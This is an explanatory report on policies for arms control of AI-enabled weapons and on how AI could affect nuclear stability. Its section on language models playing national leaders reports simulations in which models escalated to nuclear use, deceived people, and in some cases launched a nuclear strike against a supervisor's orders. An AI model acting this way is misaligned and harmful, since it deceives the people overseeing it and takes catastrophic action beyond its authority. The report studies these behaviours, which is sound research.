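# Policies that could make arms control of AI-enabled weapons more achievable

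## What arms control, AI-enabled weapons and strategic stability mean

Arms control is agreed or tacit restraint between states in developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon. A ban is a form of arms control that forbids a weapon or a use outright, while other forms set caps or rules. Governments have tried arms control with exploding bullets, battleships, poison gas, land mines and nuclear missiles. Diplomats now argue about whether it could work for weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that recognises objects, predicts events or makes plans, usually after training on large amounts of data. Governments have not yet agreed a treaty on these weapons. The practical question is what they could do now to make limits easier to reach and keep over the coming decades, above all for systems that affect the risk of nuclear war between great powers.

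### Weapons, autonomy and advice

An AI-enabled weapons system is a weapon, or a system that finds targets, warns of attack or advises commanders, in which AI performs a function that matters to the use of force. This definition is deliberately wide enough to include a missile-warning network whose software determines whether a heat signature is a launch, even though the network fires nothing. It excludes software that schedules engine repairs. Some of the small attack drones used in Ukraine are a clear example of an AI-enabled weapon. The pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and onboard vision software then makes a hit more likely by tracking the target and steering the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the radio link.

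An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition depends on this function, not on the weapon's appearance or technology. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when or where, and not every autonomous weapon relies on AI. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that predates the current wave of machine learning, needs little AI. It circles over an area, scans for the kind of radar signals it was built to attack, and dives on the source without anyone approving the strike.

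Decision-support software gives people information or recommendations and leaves the choice to them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites command applications from the defence contractors Anduril and Palantir that assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. Such software counts as an AI-enabled weapons system when AI produces the advice and the advice concerns the use of force. It is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person really decides, but it is uncertain how long that would remain true in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions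 humans must make.

These distinctions affect what a treaty would limit. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover the Harpy, which needs no AI, but not the warning network, where an error could start a nuclear war.

### The stages and forms of a limit

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms control limits by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, from the technology behind the weapon to its use in battle. Past agreements have set limits at every stage.

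| Stage | What the limit restricts | A past agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to technology | Obtaining the materials, equipment or knowledge behind a weapon | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| Development | Designing and testing a weapon | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Production | Building it, or building more than an agreed number | Washington Naval Treaty (1922), on large warships |
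| Deployment | Placing it where it is ready for use | Seabed Treaty (1971), on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor |
| Use | Employing it in war, in some ways or at all | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) |

Many agreements act at several stages at once. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines forbids development, production, stockpiling and use together.

For AI, the access stage mostly means compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Governments can count or withhold chips because they are physical objects, but a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that any regime could "bottle up" AI as a whole, because civilian firms develop it and its uses are mostly civilian. They think limits on particular military applications are more promising, which shifts the effort towards the later stages.

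Limits differ in form as well as in stage. A treaty is legally binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one determined government can block the rest. A political pledge has no legal force. Members of the Australia Group, for instance, have since 1985 coordinated controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though no treaty obliges them to. Restraint can also be tacit. Scharre and Lamberth cite the United States and the Soviet Union, which held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without signing an agreement. Long practice may become customary international law.

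In Scharre and Lamberth's reading of the historical cases, the legal status of an arms control measure had little or no bearing on whether restraint held. States complied mainly because they feared that a rival would respond to a violation in kind, and this fear did not depend on a signed agreement. Scharre and Lamberth see written agreements as a way for states to coordinate, because each side then knows what the other expects.

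A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. It does not limit weapons, so it is not arms control as defined here, though it may make arms control easier to agree on later.

### Strategic stability and the pressure to shoot first

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. States feel this pressure when their nuclear forces are vulnerable. Suppose a rival could destroy most of a state's nuclear forces in one surprise attack. (An attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them is called a counterforce attack.) In a crisis, that state's leaders have reason to fire first, because they could lose the means to reply if they wait, and because they may destroy some of the rival's weapons on the ground.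 The rival's leaders can follow this reasoning too, so they have grounds to expect an early attack and therefore to launch one themselves. Mutual fear can lead to war this way even when both governments want peace.

A rough sum shows what drives the danger. Let *W* be the damage a state expects if it waits and the rival then attacks with everything. Let *F* be the damage it expects if it strikes first and suffers only what the rival can still send back. Let *p* be the probability, in its leaders' minds, that the rival is about to attack. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, so its expected cost is *p* × *W*. Striking first looks better whenever

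*p* × *W* > *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/*W*.

If a surprise attack would leave the rival with a tenth of its weapons, *F* might be 10 where *W* is 100. By this crude calculation, a leader who puts the chance of being attacked above one in ten has a reason to strike first. If nearly all of the rival's weapons would survive, *F* is almost as high as *W*. The leader would then have to be nearly certain of an attack to have a reason to strike first, and would gain almost nothing by doing so. Real leaders do not decide by formula, and this one leaves out everything that makes nuclear war unthinkable to them, but it shows that the key quantity is how much of the rival's arsenal would survive a first strike.

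A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States usually rely on missile submarines hidden at sea for this. A state that is sure its submarines would survive can wait to confirm an alarm before responding, because it could still retaliate later. A rival that knows this has little to gain from a surprise attack. Each side is therefore safer when the other side's retaliatory forces are secure.

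In the early 1950s the United States kept its nuclear bombers crowded on a few airfields, and its strategists considered both protecting the aircraft and launching them first. President Eisenhower observed that a force in the air could be recalled, while one that stayed on the ground "might never get off". In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that weapons that threaten an enemy's society but not its nuclear forces are stabilizing, while weapons that can destroy its ability to strike back put a "premium on haste".

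Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders authorize, order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Damage to it can undo a second-strike capability as surely as damage to missile submarines, because surviving missiles are useless if no order reaches them. A false alarm in the system can also make leaders fear an attack when none is under way. AI could therefore affect stability either by helping to find and destroy hidden forces or by changing how leaders receive warnings and give orders.

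Governments define strategic stability differently. American officials mostly use the narrow sense given here. Russian officials also use the term for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or for a generally peaceful international order. China has at times declined to accept that the concept applies to it, because in its view stability requires a nuclear balance that it does not have. Delegations from the three countries could all endorse "strategic stability" as the aim of an AI agreement and mean quite different things. An old objection is that stability at the nuclear level may encourage smaller wars, because each side feels sure that the other will not escalate. This objection has some force, but it is a reason to care about conventional war as well, and hardly a reason to make nuclear forces more vulnerable.

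### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth argue that for arms control to succeed, states have to want the limit and the limit has to be workable. They built on earlier lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both considered a weapon's effectiveness arguably the most important.

Desirability is how much states want mutual restraint. It depends on a weapon's military value and on what Scharre and Lamberth call its "horribleness". They rank military value above every other factor. States find it hard to give up a weapon that works, does something no other weapon can do, or promises a decisive advantage. Horribleness includes cruel injuries and harm to civilians, but also the danger that a weapon destabilises a crisis, provokes an arms race or upsets the political order. Two rivals might therefore both prefer that neither trusts an algorithm that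 sorts radar returns to warn of a nuclear attack, even though such an algorithm is not horrible in the ordinary sense.

Restraint also has to be mutual. A government gives up a useful weapon to stop its enemies from using one, and it becomes less interested in restraint once it suspects that they have not stopped.

Feasibility is whether a wanted limit can work, and it has four parts:

- **A clear line.** Both sides must be able to tell what the agreement permits and what it forbids.
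- **The ability to comply.** A state may sincerely accept a rule that its forces cannot follow in practice. A rule that no armed drone may ever hit a civilian by mistake would be one.
- **The ability to check.** Verification is the means by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. It can involve inspectors, but satellites and ordinary intelligence have often been enough.
- **Few enough necessary parties.** A limit that two or three governments can make effective is easier to reach than one that needs a hundred.

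Verifying compliance also involves a transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The trade-off is sharper for software, since an inspector who can read a weapon's code well enough to certify it may also learn how to defeat it.

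Tractability is how likely states are to reach and keep a limit. It depends on the limit's desirability and on the ability to check compliance, and a policy makes arms control more tractable when it improves either. A technique that lets inspectors confirm what a program does without reading its code would improve the ability to check. A joint study of false alarms might raise desirability by persuading two general staffs that they face the same danger.

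Improving a part that was not the obstacle achieves little. For example, even perfect inspection will not make a rule succeed if no major power wants it. A measure can also help one part while hurting another. Scharre and Lamberth note that export controls on chips may keep control of the technology in few hands for a while, but may also push the countries that are cut off to build their own supply, which would increase the number of parties a later agreement needs.

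The test also has limits. It does not weight its parts, and someone who already knows that a ban collapsed can easily conclude that the weapon was valuable. The test is more useful for identifying a proposal's weaknesses than for predicting whether states will adopt it. The historical evidence behind it needs to be examined separately.

### Two rules under the test

Few governments would want a rule of "no AI in war", and it would fail on every part of feasibility. Armed forces would give up enormous military benefits, because they can use AI for image analysis, maintenance, logistics and much else that has no obvious connection with cruelty or instability. It would also be unclear what the rule prohibited. Scharre and Lamberth contrast it with "no gas", which any soldier can understand, and compare it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Such a pledge would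 have left unclear whether a civilian railway could carry troops. Similarly, a defence ministry could break a "no AI" rule by accident when it updated its office software. Compliance would be hard to verify, because a missile with AI can look exactly like one without, and a state could load the forbidden software after an inspection. A very large number of states would also have to join, because the technology is commercial and widespread.

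"No uncrewed vehicle may carry a nuclear warhead" is a much more workable rule. It needs no definition of AI, only a check of whether a vehicle has a crew aboard. Every state can comply, since no government mounts a nuclear warhead on a drone by mistake. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and an agreement among three of them would cover most of the danger. Most nuclear-armed states also seem to give up little militarily, because they already have missiles, submarines or crewed bombers for the task, and an uncrewed craft can go astray or lose contact with a warhead on board.

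The rule would need a definition of "vehicle" that excludes ballistic missiles, which also have no crew. Russia's Poseidon would immediately complicate that definition, because some would call this nuclear-armed craft a drone and others a very large torpedo. Russia says it has successfully tested a nuclear-capable underwater drone, according to a headline listed with Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). The rule might therefore forbid a weapon that Russia, one of the indispensable parties, already values.

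An outside observer cannot see whether a drone's payload is nuclear. Cold War negotiators had the same problem with missiles and, according to Scharre and Lamberth, usually responded by limiting whole classes of them, including conventional ones, because observers could see a missile's size but not its payload. Instruments can help if inspectors get close enough. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

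The narrower rule is not easy, but its difficulties are specific enough to work on, for example by drafting a better definition of "vehicle" or building a better detector. No comparable work would make a rule of "no AI in war" achievable.

### The limits in force in December 2026

No treaty in force is specific to AI-enabled weapons, and for the first time in more than half a century no treaty caps the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both governments said they still kept to the limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported.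 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused. On 19 November the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi also agreed that day that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer, saying that Xi urged that AI "remains under human control". In a narrower statement in November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control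 over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Older law still applies: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the treaties on the seabed and outer space, the CCW's existing protocols, and the general law of war, which covers autonomous weapons like any others. In Geneva, the CCW's parties agreed in November to continue expert talks on autonomous weapons through 2028, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding.

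### Five places to begin

Governments and their advisers disagree about what to do first. Advocates of binding law want negotiations on autonomous weapons to open now, before armed forces depend on weapons that a treaty would ban. Supporters of confidence-building measures would start with hotlines, notifications and agreed rules of conduct, which rivals can accept without giving up any weapons. Others would begin with nuclear uses of AI, where few states need to agree and all of them share the danger. Verification specialists argue that ways to check compliance must come first, because no government will stay long in an agreement if it cannot detect violations. Those who put military competition first believe that a rival will accept limits only once it concludes that it cannot win the arms race.

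## Which AI-enabled systems could make nuclear war more or less likely

AI can change the two estimates that tempt a leader to strike first in a crisis. Warning software affects how likely an attack seems, and software that tracks missile launchers affects how much of the rival's force seems likely to survive a first strike. Governments may also use AI to make their own retaliation more certain, by automating the launch order or putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. The main concern with these uses is accidents.

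There is little evidence about which AI-enabled systems could make nuclear war more or less likely. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, because armed forces have barely begun to adopt it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command and control. Most arguments therefore rely on reasoning about incentives and on accidents with older machines, though some have recently begun to draw on experiments.

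### Early warning and advice to leaders

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not believe it and reported a malfunction. Oko did not use machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Horowitz thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement. That may be too strong, since his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm, but relying on them to doubt it would have been risky.

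An American false alarm from November 1979 is a harder case for advocates of AI. Someone had loaded a training tape into a live warning computer, a mistake that people could find only by looking beyond the sensors. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce.

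No country has a large set of recorded nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train a machine-learning warning system on simulated ones, and real events may look different. A rival or a third party might also feed the system false signals. If the system works well for years, a defence ministry may cut the number of watch officers, or the officers may come to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

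A calculation with invented numbers shows why misplaced trust in a warning system matters. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a quiet night is one in 10,000, false alarms are about ten times as likely as true ones, so a well-informed officer who sees an alarm should be about 9 per cent sure of an attack. An officer who knows only that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may feel 99 per cent sure. If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack that night to one in a hundred, the well-informed officer should be about 91 per cent sure after the same alarm. Good training can therefore keep an officer calm on a quiet night, but it helps much less in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous.

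The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that, as missiles get faster, software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think and check. Software may also catch some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. Horowitz adds that armed forces want their systems to work and leaders dislike losing control over escalation, so both have reason to test such software hard and keep people in charge of it. The argument is plausible as long as leaders spend the extra minutes on checking. The benefit would disappear if they used the time to make it more practical to launch on warning, which means firing in response to an alarm before any warhead has landed.

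Software that advises leaders has the same weakness. Lin imagines AI handling every step from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, with a human leader making the final decision. This arrangement would technically satisfy pledges to keep a human in control, but the leader would know only what the software had reported.

The accidents and experiments are good evidence that warning systems fail and that people defer to machines. Nobody outside government knows how often an AI warning system would fail, or whether it would do worse than the people and older software it replaced.

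### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union took automation further with Perimeter, a Cold War system for retaliating even if the leadership could no longer give the order. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter involved no AI, and in this version people still had to act before the missiles could launch. The American system for sending launch orders also ran automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

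Automated retaliation could plausibly make a crisis more stable, much as hidden submarines do. Leaders who trust a machine to retaliate after their deaths can wait to see whether an alarm is real, and a rival gains less from trying to kill them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

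But this argument holds only if the system never mistakes a lost connection for the death of the country's leaders. A sensor fault that coincided with a communications failure could start a war that nobody had ordered. AI would make this worse if governments used it to replace the local commanders, who are the last people able to refuse to launch. Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest for states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike. He thinks autocrats may feel it too, because they often distrust their own soldiers and might want a launch to depend on fewer people.

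The historical evidence comes from one poorly documented machine that never had to perform its intended function. It shows that a superpower found the idea attractive, but very little about how safe a modern version would be.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

AI could help a rival find missile submarines and the mobile launchers that some states hide by driving them around the countryside. Drones could watch an area for long periods, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence fast enough to track a launcher almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. The US Navy research programme Task Force Ocean set out to build the data sets and software needed to track targets better than people can.

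A hypothetical example shows how much tracking could matter. A country has 100 mobile launchers, and a rival's attack would destroy each one with probability 0.80. The expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20. If better tracking raises the probability to 0.97, the expected number falls to 100 × (1 − 0.97) = 3. An increase of only about a fifth in the attacker's success rate therefore reduces the expected force left to retaliate by 85 per cent.

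Under the crude rule that striking first looks better when *p* > *F*/*W*, this gives the attacker's leaders a reason to strike at a lower perceived chance of being attacked. If damage is proportional to the number of surviving launchers, the threshold falls from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. The false alarm on a quiet night justified a belief of 9 per cent, which is below the old threshold but above the new one. The country with the launchers can work this out too, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to fire early.

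These averages hold whether or not the launchers are independent, meaning that the loss of one does not change the chance of losing another. Independence does affect how far the result may stray from the average. If the launchers are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.80¹⁰⁰, about one in five billion, before the improvement in tracking and 0.97¹⁰⁰, nearly 5 per cent, after it. Real launchers are unlikely to be independent, because they share weather, commanders and hiding methods, and because the attacker looks for them with a single network. Suppose that this network either works perfectly, with probability 0.97, or fails completely. The average is still three survivors, but there is a 97 per cent chance that none survives and a 3 per cent chance that all 100 do. The defender would greatly fear losing everything. A cautious attacker should also worry about facing all 100, because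 it cannot fully test the network before the attack.

A probability of 0.97 is also hard to reach, because the attacker has to find a launcher, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds about 80 per cent of the time. To reach 97 per cent, each step has to work 99 per cent of the time. If AI made the search perfect but the other two steps still worked 93 per cent of the time, 13 or 14 launchers in every 100 would survive. Horowitz makes this objection without the arithmetic, arguing that launchers keep moving while the attacker passes on their positions and its weapons fly, and that the defender will be trying hard to hide them.

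He is also sceptical that the oceans will become transparent. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and last a long time on little power, and radio works badly under water. Even in the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use, a navy would need so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

If these objections are right, the harm may come late or not at all. Surveillance could also calm a crisis, because a government that can see its rival's launchers in their garages has less reason to fear a surprise attack. But the rival cannot tell whether that government is looking for reassurance or for targets.

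People on both sides of the debate over whether AI could make submarines trackable rely on engineering estimates, and a government that learned to track them would probably keep it secret. Horowitz accepts that the danger grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. A state that believes its submarines might be trackable may also react long before they are.

### Uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons

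Russia's Poseidon, which President Putin described in 2018, could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz reports a dispute over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States chose not to make its new B-21 an uncrewed nuclear bomber. General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

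Uncrewed submarines and bombers could make retaliation more secure for a country with a small arsenal. Without a crew to feed and rest, a submarine might stay at sea for years, and a bomber refuelled in flight might stay up for weeks. Fewer would then be in port or on a runway when an attack came. If the country felt safer as a result, it would have less reason to fire early.

An uncrewed submarine's endurance also makes it dangerous. Nobody is on board to notice that an order makes no sense or that the navigation has gone wrong. Recalling the submarine could also be difficult, because the same physics that hides it from enemy sensors makes it hard for its own headquarters to contact. A rival that suspected a nuclear drone was near its coast would expect very little warning of an attack, and in a crisis might try to destroy the drone before it could strike.

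Horowitz thinks most countries will avoid these weapons because they want tight control over anything nuclear, though he calls Russia "a large caveat". There is hardly any evidence either way, because the only example is a disputed weapon with no known operating record. The case for caution is based on how much damage a single accident could do.

### Fast attacks that reach nuclear command

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no government puts it in a nuclear system. Lin imagines an AI authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner may conclude that the enemy is disabling them to prepare for a nuclear strike. A cyberattack on a network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders could have the same effect, since the victim may not know the intruder's aim.

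Armed forces want AI partly so that they can act before an opponent has time to respond. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it won't have time to think through a decision about its nuclear weapons. It could respond by adopting launch on warning or by giving lower commanders advance permission to fire, both of which make a mistaken launch more likely.

Horowitz counters that war planners already expect to consider nuclear weapons when a conventional war is going badly and time is short, so a quicker defeat need not undermine deterrence. He grants that shared command systems complicate this. AI might even help, though that benefit is as speculative as the danger. If it let a defender find an intruder and restore communications quickly, the government could still reach its forces and would have less reason to rush.

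Still, this danger deserves more attention than the popular image of a computer with the launch codes. The software that attacked the satellites would be working as its owner intended, so the usual reassurance that armed forces will not field a nuclear system that might malfunction does not apply. The evidence consists of scenarios, but they require only that two armed forces fight quickly and that one of them uses some of the same equipment for its conventional and nuclear forces.

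### Language models in the role of national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have looked for more direct evidence by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. The experiments matter because similar models may soon help write the assessments and options that real leaders read, even though nobody seriously proposes putting a chatbot in charge.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, the model chose for every country from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios, one peaceful at the start, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. Nuclear actions made up about 7 per cent of the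 choices of GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. One of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear actions made up roughly 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the choices of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

Developers have since replaced all five models, so these rates are out of date. Two other results have held up better. Every model built up its armed forces even when the game began peacefully, and escalation sometimes jumped within a single turn in ways the researchers could not predict. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from scholarship that focuses far more on how wars escalate than on how they de-escalate, but did not test this.

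In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. They ran 14,400 simulations, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Fujimoto and Benz report that models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and in some cases launched a nuclear strike against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the problem and, according to the survey, often made it worse.

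Payne, of King's College London, ran the most elaborate of these games and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games with 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

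Full-scale nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of these cases and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 was also the clearest example of how much the setting matters. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

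A newer and much larger test had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. Threats were far more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. When the researchers asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

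Part of the gap between 95 per cent and 1.9 per cent comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne counted games in which at least one player used a nuclear weapon, and his games lasted 16 turns on average. If two players each chose nuclear use at random in 1.9 per cent of their decisions, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably due more to the game itself. It had winners and losers, its accidents could only make matters worse, and the model was told in at least one scenario that "this opportunity may not come again". Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial.

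So neither rate is an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. A model has no population to lose, and no game reproduces the advisers and officers who would argue with its recommendation. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) notes that all of Payne's games took place in English. Jensen and colleagues report Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Comparisons with humans are also scarce. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that simulation had no nuclear options.

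The experiments show that a model's advice is inconsistent. It can change when the scenario includes a deadline or a different country, or when the same scenario is run again. This makes it hard for a defence ministry to certify a model as safe for a crisis, because the ministry cannot test every form the crisis might take.

### Trust, reliability and confidence in retaliation

Hopeful and alarming stories about AI and nuclear war can both be internally consistent, and Horowitz offers a way to judge when each is likely to be right. He argues that the risk depends on the gap between how much people trust a system and how reliable it is, and he expects this gap to change over time in three stages.

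When a technology is new, people expect more of it than it can deliver. Armed forces that field it at this stage may rely on it too much. In 2003, American air-defence crews placed too much confidence in the Patriot missile system's identification of aircraft, which led to deaths from friendly fire. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for nuclear stability. After some failures, armed forces may trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. A government at this stage might reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, trust comes to match the technology's reliability.

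The argument implies that progress is most dangerous at a moderate pace, when software is impressive enough to deploy but still fails in serious ways. Very slow progress is fairly safe because nobody will want to deploy the system, and very fast progress may be safe too because the system soon becomes reliable. Surveillance is an exception, since better tracking threatens hidden forces however reliable it is.

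Horowitz admits that his stages are notional and that some technologies skip them. The bigger problem is the last stage, when trust is supposed to settle at the right level. People learn how far to trust a navigation app by using it every day and noticing when it is wrong. A missile-warning system can build up a record of false alarms, but nobody can observe how it performs in a real nuclear attack, so trust in it may never reach the right level, or may do so only by luck. Trusting it slightly too little would be better than slightly too much, and Horowitz suggests that a small shortage of trust could guard against automation bias in detecting missile attacks.

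Horowitz also argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less it needs to risk dangerous uses of AI. This could explain why American officials sound unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, and why North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. The argument explains Russia less well. New START set the same limits on Russian and American strategic forces, yet Russia has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz points to Russia's sense of weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is reasonable, but it means confidence in retaliation is only part of the explanation.

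If the claim is even roughly right, the five kinds of system have to be judged together. A country that believes its rival's AI can find its launchers will lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. It will then have more reason to automate its retaliation or to launch on warning. Either step would make it depend on software when a false alarm would do the most harm.

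## The case for negotiating binding law now

Advocates of a treaty begin with autonomous weapons, most of which are unrelated to nuclear forces. Their concern is mainly humanitarian. A machine that picks its own targets may kill civilians, and there may be nobody to hold responsible. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* reported. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has demanded such rules since 2013, and Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many other states also support them.

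No side disputes that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. Russia and some other states think these rules are enough. Supporters of a treaty reply that the rules depend on complex judgements, which the UN human rights office doubts a machine can make. They argue for acting now on the grounds of timing, stigma and the weakness of voluntary rules.

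### Why start with a treaty

One argument for negotiating now is that armed forces give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published four days before November's conference in Geneva, Amnesty International called for negotiations before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". An army that has bought a weapon, trained with it and planned its battles around it has more to lose from a ban. Stop Killer Robots also warns that autonomous weapons are fairly cheap to make and could multiply quickly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Each government that acquires them is another whose consent a later limit might need. The usual precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which came before armies relied on them.

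This is the best of the three arguments, but it may already be out of date. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Brazil's delegate told the conference that the rules were already late. If he is right, negotiators have good reason to hurry, but less chance of success than they had ten years ago.

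Campaigners also expect clear law to create stigma, so that a government using a banned weapon would have to explain itself to allies, voters and the press even if it never signed the treaty. India seems to take this possibility seriously, since it told other governments in September that they should avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies". But stigma requires someone to notice the violation. A doctor can recognise a mine injury, whereas a drone's wreckage may not reveal whether a person or software chose the target. Breaking a rule against weapons that seek out people would probably attract more stigma than breaking a rule about how closely an operator must supervise a machine, because the public could understand the first rule and journalists would have some chance of documenting a breach.

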